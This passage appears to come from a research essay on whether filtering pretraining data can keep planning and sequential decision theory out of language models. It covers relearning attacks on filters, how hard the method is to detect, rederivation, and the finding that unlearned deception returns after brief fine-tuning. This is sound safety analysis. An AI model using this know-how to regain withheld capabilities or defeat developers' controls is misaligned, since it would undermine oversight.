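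Marosi and Antal argue that both trends follow from their results. Larger models usually reach a lower background loss, where corpus support is smaller and the deficit is wider. A lower background loss also makes the skill easier to add. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on medicine, and their 12 smaller models showed no trend between 20 million and 300 million parameters in the amount of training needed to relearn the skill.

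The second trend also depends on how one measures the training needed to regain the skill. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters and reported this training in tokens. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model of the same size.

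| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

The largest model had about nine times as much pretraining as the smallest, so the training needed to regain the skill fell steeply as a share of pretraining for both ordinary filters. The number of tokens needed fell slightly with the document filter and rose with the token filter. Part of that rise may come from a change in the token filter, which removed 20% of tokens for the largest model and 15% for the others. The number of tokens is the more useful measure because an attacker has to find and pay for them, and by that measure the filters did not clearly weaken over this range of models.

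The last column adds a method that uses the removed documents to weaken the skill. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of these documents. The largest model then needed about 20 times as many tokens to relearn the skill as with document filtering alone, with little effect on general text. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every model still caught up, and that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining. They also warn that if the classifier selects a harmless document by mistake, the method trains the model to predict that document worse too. That would be a serious drawback for reasoning backwards from a goal, because the selected documents would include recipes and project plans.

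None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filters become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it, a U-shaped trend. A capable enough model might learn a skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful in a prompt. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

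### Why the biology filter held

The filtered biology models seem to contradict the finding that models can relearn a filtered skill with little training. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, but the models never quite caught up with unfiltered ones. Marosi and Antal note that this was only 0.055% of those models' pretraining, whereas their Rust model received 13%. The attack on the biology filter may have been too short.

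The biology attack used only papers on the withheld subject, while the 500 million tokens that restored skill in Rust were ordinary web text containing about 1.1 million tokens of Rust. The biology models therefore received more than 250 times as much text on their withheld subject, but recovered less.

The biology attack used a learning rate about 13 times lower, so each step changed the weights less, which may explain part of the difference. The tests also differed. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends on facts but also on vocabulary and style, which a filtered model can pick up quickly. The WMDP questions test knowledge of particular results, many of them unrelated to one another.

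The most important difference is probably that all Rust code shares the same syntax, so training on 21,000 tokens of it can improve predictions on the rest, whereas a paper on one virus mostly doesn't help answer questions about another. If so, the biology filter held up because its targets were separate facts with little supporting text in the corpus, and a model would regain a general method more the way it regains Rust. Nobody has yet tested this properly by filtering both kinds of target from one model and restoring them in the same way.

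### If nobody returns the data

The amount of training needed to relearn a withheld skill matters only if someone has text about the skill and can train the model on it. If a company keeps the weights private and allows no further training, the deficit is the relevant measure. It widened as the chess models improved, which is good for the company.

The results from games without checks apply in either case. The filter had removed every check and nobody gave those models any examples, yet they still put about half of their probability on legal replies. A developer who withholds a method perfectly and guards the weights should still expect the model to learn some of it, in proportion to the method's corpus support.

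Developers can also return the data by accident, for example by filtering a later stage of training less carefully than the pretraining corpus. Marosi and Antal tested a partial return by restoring only 10% of the in-check targets. The chess models that had never trained on these targets reached the 60% level in 5 of 13 cases, whereas models that had once learned king safety reached it in 51 of 52. A small leak late in training is therefore less dangerous after filtering than after unlearning, though it was sometimes enough to teach a filtered model the skill.

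## What a filter for sequential decision theory would have to catch

Software can detect whether a chess king is in check or whether a page contains Rust code. Sequential decision theory is harder to detect because people apply its central formula under many names, and often without naming it.

### The Bellman equation

The theory describes a decision-maker who moves through a series of situations, called states. In each state the decision-maker chooses an action, which brings an immediate reward and leads to another state, perhaps partly by chance. The value of a state is the most that the decision-maker can expect to collect from then on by choosing well. The Bellman equation gives the value $V(s)$ of a state *s*:

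$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \,\right].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest.

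Suppose the discount is 0.9. In state A, a player can take 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on to state B. In B, the player can take 5, or gamble for 12 at even odds. The calculation starts at the end:

$$V(B) = \max(5,\ 0.5 \times 12) = 6, \qquad V(A) = \max(4,\ 1 + 0.9 \times 6) = 6.4.$$

The best plan is to take 1, go to B and gamble. A player who compared only the immediate rewards would take 4. A very impatient player would too, because 1 + 6γ is less than 4 when the discount factor γ is below 0.5.

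The mathematician Richard Bellman set out this approach in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). Listing every possible sequence of decisions and picking the best soon becomes impractical. Ten decisions with three options each allow 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sequences. If each stage has only five possible states, working backwards takes 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 calculations. The shortcut relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: however someone reached a state, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for that state.

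Bellman's first equation in that paper has no immediate reward, discount or probability. It is

$$f_N(p) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p)),$$

where $f_N(p)$ is the best final result from state *p* with *N* decisions left, and $T_k(p)$ is the state that decision *k* produces. A filter that searched for the modern formula would miss it.

### The same calculation without the words

On Thursday, a shopkeeper has one crate of peaches left, and a café offers her £40 for it. She could instead sell a few peaches over the counter for £10 and keep the rest until Saturday. She could then sell them to a neighbour for £50 or take them to the fair, where she would make £120 if it stayed dry and nothing if it rained. At this time of year it rains on half of Saturdays. She thinks about Saturday first. The fair should bring in £60 on average, which beats the neighbour's £50. A tenth of the fruit will have gone soft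 by then, so she counts on £54. Adding Thursday's £10 makes £64, which is more than the café's £40, so she turns the café down.

This is the example above with every amount multiplied by ten and spoiled fruit in place of the discount. A blocklist for decision theory, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for biology, might include "Bellman equation", "value function", "backward induction" and "Markov decision process" (the standard name for a problem of this kind). The peach story contains none of these terms. Blocking words it does contain, such as "Saturday" or "keep", would remove much of the web.

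Even the theory's vocabulary overlaps with everyday language. Bellman used the words "state", "stage", "policy" and "return", which also appear in writing about government, theatre, insurance and tax.

A classifier trained on textbook chapters would probably label the story about the shopkeeper's peaches as a page about shops, while one trained on many such stories should do better. A large current model, if asked whether the shopkeeper settles her later choice before her earlier one, would very likely correctly answer yes. But the answer would also be yes for a lot of text that nobody wants to remove.

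### One recursion in many fields

Route finding is the simplest case. RAND's *On a routing problem* (1956) looks for the quickest route through a network of cities where traffic and bad roads make travel times out of proportion to distance. The software manual LINDO's *Shortest Route Problem* writes the recursion for the shortest distance as

$$F(i) = \min_j\,[D(i,j) + F(j)],$$

where $D(i,j)$ is the length of the road from *i* to *j* and $F(j)$ is the shortest remaining distance from *j*. The maximum has become a minimum, and the discount and the element of chance have gone.

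Another version works forwards from the starting point and doesn't look like backward reasoning, but its final distances satisfy the same kind of equation. According to *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem* (2012), Ford's 1956 scheme starts with a provisional distance of zero for the starting point and infinity for everywhere else. Whenever a road offers a shorter way to a town, the program lowers that town's distance, and it stops when it can't lower any more distances. For example, if a town's distance is 10 and a road of length 3 reaches it from a town at distance 4, its new distance is 7.

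In chess, an opponent takes the place of chance. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a program that assumes its opponent will always find the best reply. Haworth's *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (2020) reprints a paper from 1965 in which Bellman wrote this as

$$f(p) = \max_{W} \min_{B} f(T_B T_W\, p),$$

where *f* is 1 if White wins from position *p*, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $T_W$ and $T_B$ are a move by White and Black's reply. The full game has far too many positions for this, but Bellman saw a way to handle endings with only kings and pawns. Pawn moves and captures can't be undone, so they divide the game into separate groups of positions. Within a group only the two kings move, which allows at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 arrangements.

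Speech recognisers long relied on the Viterbi algorithm, which involves no decision-maker. For each moment of a recording and each possible sound, it uses the scores from the moment before to compute the score of the most likely sequence ending in that sound. Biologists use the same kind of recursion to model animals' choices. For example, a small bird in winter may have to choose between a sheltered bush with few seeds and an open field with many seeds and some hawks. The better choice depends on how fat the bird is and how much daylight remains.

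| Field | What the "value" is | Typical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Route finding | Shortest remaining distance | shortest path, network |
| Speech decoding | Score of the likeliest sequence so far | Viterbi, hidden states |
| Chess programs | Result with best play by both sides | minimax, game tree |
| Option pricing | Worth of a right to buy or sell a share | early exercise, expiry |
| Inventory control | Lowest expected cost from now on | reorder point, holding cost |
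| Animal foraging | Chance of surviving the winter | energy reserves, predation |
| Household economics | Satisfaction over a lifetime | consumption, saving |

Option pricing comes closest to the peach story. Someone with the right to sell a share at a fixed price can use that right today or wait, just as the shopkeeper can accept the café's offer or wait for Saturday. Bellman's 1954 paper mentions stock policies for department stores, investment programmes for universities and the scheduling of patients at a clinic. His 1957 book, *Dynamic Programming*, includes applications to economics, logistics, communication theory and control.

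The recursion can be written without numbers. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) mentions Natural Language Reinforcement Learning, an approach that restates the value function and the Bellman equation entirely in ordinary language. A judgement such as "this position looks safe but leads nowhere" can replace a numerical value.

### Recognising a method under another story

Programming contests provide some evidence on how well people and software can spot a method that the text does not name. Contest problems are often written as short stories, and experts tag them with the algorithms that solve them. In *Predicting Algorithm Classes for Programming Word Problems*, Athavale, Naik and colleagues (2019) gave 100 such problems to five recent computer science graduates, with a list of 20 tags and some examples of each. The graduates' average F1 score was 0.52, and the best scored 11 points above the worst.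 On an easier task with five equally common tags, the best classifier was right 63% of the time. The classifiers were small and from before the era of large language models, but the graduates' scores suggest that the task is hard for people too.

Search engines also have difficulty matching texts by method. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls a match "analogical" when a document and a query share a solution strategy or a theorem. A filter for a method would need to find matches of this kind. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a test with 1,384 queries, some of which require such matches. The leading search model scored 59.0 out of 100 on ordinary searches and 18.3 on BRIGHT. By October 2026, a system that reasons about a query before searching, described in *Learning When to Think* (2026), had raised the BRIGHT score to 34.7. These scores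 are averages over many types of query, and a classifier built for a single method might do better than a general search engine.

*AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) isolated the problem more cleanly. Each of its 402 questions gives a contest problem and asks which of four others needs the same algorithm. The right answer tells a different story, while the three wrong ones tell similar stories but need different algorithms. Software that compared the wording was right only 7–22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong answers with similar wording. The best of 12 language models, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 65.9%. Dynamic programming was among the methods the models had difficulty identifying, because it applies in such different circumstances. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would presumably do much better.

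Drafting a solution to every problem before comparing them raised o3-mini's score to about 75%. Even bad drafts helped, as a small model that could solve only 16% of the problems improved from 43% to 54%. When Li and Mooney instead ran search software on the drafts, simple word matching worked better than embeddings, probably because a draft tends to contain the name of the method, which the story leaves out.

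A developer could use the same technique for filtering, by having a language model restate the reasoning in each document in technical terms and then searching the restatements with a keyword list. At 500 tokens per restatement, processing the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus would require generating about 205 billion tokens, more than a third as many as each of their models trained on. That would be expensive but possible for a large company. Filtering this way would also make the definition of the target more important, since a good enough model can find some planning in almost any story.

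### Four possible targets

A developer who wants to remove sequential decision theory might be trying to remove its vocabulary, its theorems, the working algorithm or the general habit of weighing later consequences. No published count seems to exist for any of these, so the shares below are rough estimates, and those for vocabulary, theorems and the algorithm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The last column assumes 98% recall on 410 million documents.

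| Target | Text that contains it | Estimated share of web documents | Documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A course page on reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 8,000 |
| Theorems | A proof that repeated updates lead to the right values | 0.01% | 800 |
| Working algorithm | Route-planning code, or the peach calculation | 1% | 80,000 |
| Habit of weighing later consequences | A novel in which a couple save up for a farm | 10–50% | 0.8–4 million |

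The estimate for vocabulary is about half the share that Marosi and Antal found for Rust, another technical subject with a large following. The algorithm should be more common because so much software uses it, and a corpus with a lot of code would contain more of it. Of the 1,159 single-tag contest problems that Athavale and colleagues collected, 12% were tagged as dynamic programming, but contests favour such problems. The estimate for the habit covers most advice, much fiction and nearly all writing about public policy.

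Removing the vocabulary is feasible but would achieve little. The training data would still include code that applies the Bellman equation, even if it might no longer explain what the equation is. Removing the theorems would take out the proofs that the method works and the conditions under which it does, but few people need either to use a route planner.

Most developers would probably have the working algorithm in mind. The habit is partly a propensity, and it is closest to what might worry them, a model that pursues distant goals, but it also makes a model's advice worth having. If half of all documents display the habit, a filter with 98% recall leaves almost 4% of its original density, by the earlier residual-share formula.

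### Where labellers would disagree

Labellers can mostly identify the vocabulary by checking a list, with a few exceptions such as "bellman" meaning a hotel porter and "dynamic programming languages", which are unrelated to dynamic programming. A mathematician can recognise the theorems fairly easily. However, a chess coach's advice to forget past mistakes and find the best move now also contains the principle of optimality, and a labeller would have to decide whether that counts.

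The algorithm needs a more careful definition. A workable rule might be that the text must contain at least two choices, that the earlier one must affect the later one, and that someone must evaluate the later choice to settle the earlier one. The peach story meets this rule, but advice to take an umbrella does not, because it involves only one choice. The cook who counts back from dinner time is a borderline case. Subtracting cooking times from seven o'clock is reasoning backwards from a goal, but the cook may have no later choice to evaluate, so a strict labeller would keep the recipe and a lenient one would remove it. The rule also does not cover the Viterbi algorithm, because nobody chooses anything in it, though a model that learned it would have learned the recursion.

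Sometimes a problem's label depends on its numbers. One contest problem that Athavale and colleagues reproduce asks for the fewest banknotes that make up a given sum, using notes of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 dollars. Experts tagged it as both dynamic programming and "greedy", which here means always taking the largest note that fits. Both methods work with these notes. But if the notes were 1, 10 and 25 dollars, the greedy method would pay $30 with six notes, one 25 and five ones, instead of three tens. Solving the problem would then require some looking ahead.

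Text can also give the results of the method without describing the method itself. Bellman's 1954 paper includes a puzzle about two gold mines and one machine. At each stage the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of a mine's remaining gold or breaks down permanently. The best policy, which Bellman obtained from the recursion, is to choose the mine with the highest ratio of expected immediate gain to risk of breakdown. Suppose one mine offers an expected 18 ounces at a 10% risk of breakdown and the other 30 ounces at a 40% risk. The ratios are 180 and 75, so the machine should go to the first mine, even though its expected gain is smaller.

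A foreman who tells his crew to work the safe seam first is passing on this conclusion, though his advice doesn't show where it came from. Bellman warned that the rule fails in more complicated problems, so a model that had learned only the advice would sometimes be wrong where the full calculation is right. Removing all such advice would also remove a lot of practical knowledge about mining, farming and money, but keeping it would leave the model with many correct answers to planning problems.

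A developer could instead use a model's internal features to label text, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, since a model may well have features for considering the future. The labels would be consistent and easy to produce, but someone would still have to choose the features and decide how active they must be for a text to count, which means answering the same questions about the cook and the foreman. This is less of a problem for medicine, because people mostly agree on what belongs to the subject.

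### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have filtered planning, game theory or reinforcement learning out of a language model's training data. The closest is Marosi and Antal's work on chess, Othello and other domains, where a program could identify every target exactly by applying the rules of the game. They withheld examples of king safety in chess and of the Othello rule that a player without a legal move must pass. When they restored the examples, models learned the Othello rule within about eight training steps. However, these rules only cover what a player may do, and a player can follow them without planning.

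Researchers have tried to remove one general behaviour, deception, after training. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a method that reduced deception in two 32-billion-parameter models from 50–67% to 1–2.5%. Standard methods either left the deception in place or made the models ignore the surrounding instructions, including legitimate ones. The new method avoided both problems, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the behaviour. Planning would probably be harder to isolate than deception, since models need it for so many legitimate tasks.

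Chess could provide a closer test. A chess program can score every move in a game twice, first looking one move ahead and then ten. Some moves, such as giving up a bishop to win the queen four moves later, look bad on the short search and good on the long one. Researchers could withhold these moves as training targets, much as Marosi and Antal withheld replies to check, and keep the others. They could then test the model on new positions where only such a move wins.

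## Whether a model could rederive a method it was never taught

Even a perfect filter might fail to keep sequential decision theory from a model, because the model could work the theory out from the text that remains. Such rederivation seems especially likely for a compact idea. The argument for expecting it has four premises:

1. The method is short to state, given what remains in the corpus.
2. Many routes lead to it.
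3. A capable model can follow at least one of them.
4. Tasks or further training reward the model for doing so.

If all four are true, a developer can delete every text about the method and still end up with a model that uses it. If some are only partly true, filtering may delay the method or make it less reliable without preventing it.

### How short is short

A filter that deletes every copy of a random 40-digit password removes it permanently, even though the password is much shorter than any explanation of sequential decision theory. There are 10<sup>40</sup> possibilities, and a program that tried a billion a second would need about 10<sup>23</sup> years to find the right one.

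What matters is how much someone would have to add to the remaining text to get the target. The standard measure is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, define as

$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p, y) = x\}.$$

Here *x* is the target, and *p* is a program, $\ell(p)$ bits long, for a universal computer *U*, which can run any program. The text *y* is given to *p* as input and does not count toward its length. So $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*.

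Suppose *y* is a corpus of a trillion characters. If the password is still in the corpus, the program can just give its position, which takes $\log_2 10^{12} \approx 40$ bits. If a filter has deleted the password, the program must contain all 40 digits, which takes $\log_2 10^{40} \approx 133$ bits. (Both figures leave out a few fixed instructions.) The rest of the corpus doesn't make the program shorter, because nothing in it depends on the password.

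A model would need much less outside information to rederive the Bellman equation than to recover a lock's combination. The remaining corpus still explains addition, averages and how to pick the best of several options, and with those concepts the equation can be stated in one sentence. Many different sentences or short programs would express it correctly, whereas only one string of digits opens the lock.

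A guess at the equation can also be partly right. Someone who tries out a rule on a small planning problem can compare its answer with a list of all possible plans, see where the rule goes wrong and improve it. If a 40-digit lock clicked at each correct digit, a burglar would need at most 400 tries instead of 10<sup>40</sup>. Without such feedback, a model has only a 50% chance of getting even a single bit right, such as whether a certain viral vector works. The premise about shortness should therefore also require that the model have some way of checking its guesses.

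No general procedure can compute conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and no general procedure can tell which of them run forever. Writing down a short description of a method shows that one exists, but a developer can't use this measure to certify that a filter has kept a model from rederiving the method.

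*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point without the mathematics. It divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. In its example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer who removes "tiger" from a model leaves in place all the concepts that define it, and removing "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Filtering has the same limitation, because a new model trained on data with every reference to tigers removed would still learn those concepts.

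A developer could hardly remove the sums, averages and comparisons behind the Bellman equation either. But in the cases that Shumailov and colleagues discuss, a user defines a tiger in the prompt. A model that has to derive the equation without being told which operations to combine has a harder task.

### A short question with a long answer

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that a result can be far easier to state than to prove. Stating it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, takes a single name because Lean's mathematical library already defines it. The proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026, takes 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

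The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took 167 years to find but was quick to check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this difference. A program of a few lines could check all possible Lean proofs in order of length and print the first that proves the hypothesis. A proof therefore has a short description, given the library. But there are 64<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1806</sup>, texts of only 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 64, so the program would never finish in practice.

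In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the physicist Charles Bennett explains logical depth, a measure he devised that counts running time. An object has logical depth *d*, with *s* bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than necessary. Roughly, a deep object takes a long time to compute from its shortest description. The password is shallow because a program that contains its digits only has to print them.

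Bennett also defines the depth of one object relative to another, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. A method is deep relative to a corpus if every nearly shortest program for getting from the corpus to the method is slow. Filtering out such a method could delay a capable model for a long time, even if the method is short to state. As with Kolmogorov complexity, proof is possible in only one direction, since one can prove with enormous effort that an object is deep but can never prove that it is shallow. So nobody can prove that the Bellman equation is easy to rederive, although someone may demonstrate it by rederiving it.

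The Riemann hypothesis also shows that the premise about capable models depends on the date. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. No mathematician or earlier model had proved it before. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages.

The hypothesis is harder to prove than the Bellman equation, though, because once someone has written the equation down, the proof for a problem with a fixed number of steps takes a paragraph. The hypothesis is also too easy a comparison in one respect, since mathematicians had known for generations exactly what they were trying to prove, while a model that has never seen dynamic programming would first have to notice that there is something to look for.

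### How people found the method

History gives a rough idea of how hard that is. In 1654 Blaise Pascal worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Two players have each put in 32 coins, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when one has two wins and the other has one. Pascal looked one round ahead. If the leader won that round he would get 64, and if he lost, the score would be level and he would be due 32. He should therefore get

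$$\frac{64 + 32}{2} = 48.$$

This is the averaging half of the Bellman equation. It has no maximum because the players have nothing to choose.

The half that deals with choices came almost three centuries later, when several people found versions of it within about ten years. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied when an inspector should accept a batch of goods, reject it, or test one more item. Pierre Massé, a French engineer, published a book in 1946 on how much water to release from a hydroelectric reservoir and how much to keep for a dry season. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games describes two opponents whose moves decide both the immediate payoff and the game they play next. Bellman developed his general version at RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1950s.

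These starting points differ enough to support the premise that the method can be discovered in many ways, but the discoveries were not completely independent. Shapley and Bellman both spent time at RAND, and American mathematicians knew Wald's work. Massé seems to have been the most isolated of the four.

The long gap before them is evidence on the other side. Everyone who read Pascal had half of the equation, and hardly anyone went looking for the rest. People may have had little use for the full equation before they ran power grids and wartime factories, or before computers could do the arithmetic. A model that gets planning problems every day has more use for it.

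The gap also suggests that the step from averaging to choosing required a guess as well as deduction. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes this view of discoveries in general, placing them on a small frontier of plausible conjectures with a vast area of falsehoods beyond. It uses the Good–Turing statistical rule to estimate how much lies outside the training data. If 50 of 1,000 statements in a sample express facts that occur only once, about 5% of further statements from the same source should express new facts.

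The rule assumes that facts are missing by chance. A filter removes one subject on purpose, so the estimate is little help in judging whether a model could recover that subject. The idea of a frontier is more useful. The paper finds that the frontier does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations, which is a serious problem in sciences where a test needs a laboratory. By contrast, a model that guesses a wrong planning rule can discover the error by working through a small example.

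### Twenty algorithms to reinvent

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came closest to testing rederivation directly. Training a new model without a given algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning to make three small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, forget 20 well-known algorithms one at a time. The training rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, as scored by another model. Afterwards, 90% to 96% of answers to test questions revealed nothing about the algorithm, depending on the model.

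The researchers then gave the model programming problems that the forgotten algorithm solves efficiently. The model could run code and submit a solution. If the solution failed, the same unlearned model wrote a diagnosis and tried again. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm without a hint and another 128 with a hint about the general approach.

Several of the algorithms use dynamic programming. Kadane's algorithm finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. If $x_i$ is the number at position *i*, and $b_i$ is the best sum of a stretch that ends there, then

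$$b_i = \max(x_i,\ b_{i-1} + x_i).$$

For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the values of *b* are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, so the best sum is 5. Floyd–Warshall and Bellman–Ford find shortest routes by improving provisional distances. The table gives success rates without a hint and with the general hint.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | 96.1%, 96.1% | 82.8%, 82.0% | 98.4%, 100% |
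| Floyd–Warshall | 42.2%, 87.5% | 0.8%, 5.5% | 96.9%, 89.1% |
| Bellman–Ford | 22.7%, 41.4% | 0%, 83.6% | 34.4%, 81.2% |
| Moore's majority vote | 0%, 0% | 0%, 5.5% | 0%, 3.1% |
| Strassen | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without a hint. Most of these were hard, such as Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers with fewer multiplications. An exception is Moore's majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and one counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. This method is about as short as Kadane's rule, but all 384 attempts to find it failed. If the attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, at least one success would have been about 98% likely.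 A short, checkable method can therefore be very hard for a particular model to find.

The successes with dynamic programming are weaker evidence for rederivation than they seem. A model that had unlearned Kadane's algorithm still retained the Bellman equation, Floyd–Warshall and many other uses of dynamic programming, so it only had to apply a familiar method to one more problem. A model trained without any dynamic programming would have to invent the method. Unlearning also tends to leave traces of what was removed in the weights, and the prompts contained hints. For example, the instruction to invent a shortest-route algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of places revealed that a fast solution existed.

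Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as a rough upper limit on what current models could invent. This seems fair for models of the size they tested, but it can't be a limit for the strongest current models, which have proved results that no textbook contains.

Helping Qwen3-4B-Thinking persist raised its success rate but not the number of algorithms it recovered. Without any diagnosis of its failures, it wrote less each round and succeeded in 20.5% of attempts. Its own diagnoses raised the rate to 30.1%, and those of a much stronger model raised it to 36.6%. In all three cases, it recovered ten of the 20 algorithms. The premise about many routes depends on whether those routes fail independently. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of success overall, but if they all fail because the model lacks the same idea, adding more routes or attempts doesn't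 help.

The researchers also tried a milder intervention on four models, including two with about 30 billion parameters. They prevented each model from writing the algorithm's name, without changing the weights. Success rates fell by 23.2 percentage points on average, but the models still solved 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8% before. Names evidently help a model recall a method, so a filter that removed only the vocabulary of sequential decision theory might at least make the rest harder to recall.

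The results with hints support Shumailov and colleagues' warning about prompts, since a user who already knows the method can supply what the model couldn't find itself. One general hint raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's success rate on Bellman–Ford from zero to 83.6%. With step-by-step instructions, the average success rate over all 20 algorithms rose from 6.6% to 46.6% for this model and from about a third to nearly three quarters for the other two.

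### Models with a cutoff date

A model trained only on old text would be a cleaner test, because nobody has to remove knowledge from it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, notes that even the examples for its chat version come from reference works of that period.

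All this text predates the work of Wald, Massé, Shapley and Bellman, as well as modern programming languages. The cutoff therefore filters out almost all of the vocabulary and theorems of dynamic programming, and nearly all code that uses it. The cooks, the chess columns and Blaise Pascal remain in the data. A researcher could give the model the shopkeeper's peach problem, then longer versions with too many possible plans to list, and see whether it finds the shortcut. Nobody appears to have published such a test for sequential decision theory.

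Most reports about these models concern events after their training cutoff. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) describes answers from talkie in which a second world war is unlikely and 2026 has steamships and penny novels. This is some evidence that the cutoff works, but it has no bearing on rederivation, because nobody could have deduced the history of the 20th century from the newspapers of 1930.

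Text from after the cutoff can also leak into the corpus, for instance when a later edition of an old book has a modern introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how well a model predicts text about each event and whether the model can answer a question about it. A right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, and even one about an earlier event might come from a modern account in the corpus.

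Checks for leaks need a comparison with other models. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures how well a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff predicts chronicles of the years before and after that date. Its predictions were worse for the later years, but so were those of models without the cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test text. A leaked method would be even harder to detect than a leaked event, because an event has a date, while a page that uses backward reasoning may not mention anything modern.

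Failure on the peach problem would be hard to interpret because Talkie is small by current standards and lacks nearly a century of mathematics besides dynamic programming. Success would be much stronger evidence that models can rederive the method, if the researchers could rule out a leak into the training data.

### Learning to plan from rewards

A model may also pick up the method by practising, without reading about it or working it out in words. Take the earlier example of a player who can take 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on to a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 12. Suppose a program starts by choosing at random, and training makes a choice more likely when the total reward is high. Leaving out the discount, taking 4 always brings 4, while taking 1 and going on brings an average of

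$$1 + \frac{5 + 6}{2} = 6.5.$$

Training will therefore teach the program to give up 3 now for more later. The program never has to calculate what the second choice is worth, and it couldn't explain the Bellman equation afterwards.

Chess networks show that such training can produce something like planning inside a model. In 2024, Erik Jenner and others examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In positions with a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The network's designers hadn't instructed it to represent future moves, but they had built planning into the training procedure by training it on the results of a search through possible continuations.

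Language models are often trained with a value function, the *V* in the Bellman equation. In PPO, a common training method, a second network provides this function by estimating how much reward is still to come at each point in an answer. A developer could filter every mention of value functions out of the corpus and still use one to train the model.

However, rewards can only strengthen something that the model already does now and then. If a model tries a strategy once in 10,000 answers, it has about a 10% chance of trying it at all in 1,000 practice answers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this limit with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

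They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game in the same way with PPO. Both started out poor. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning:

- Checking intermediate results.
- Abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- Setting subgoals.
- Working backwards from the target.

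Qwen had all four more often than Llama before the training began.

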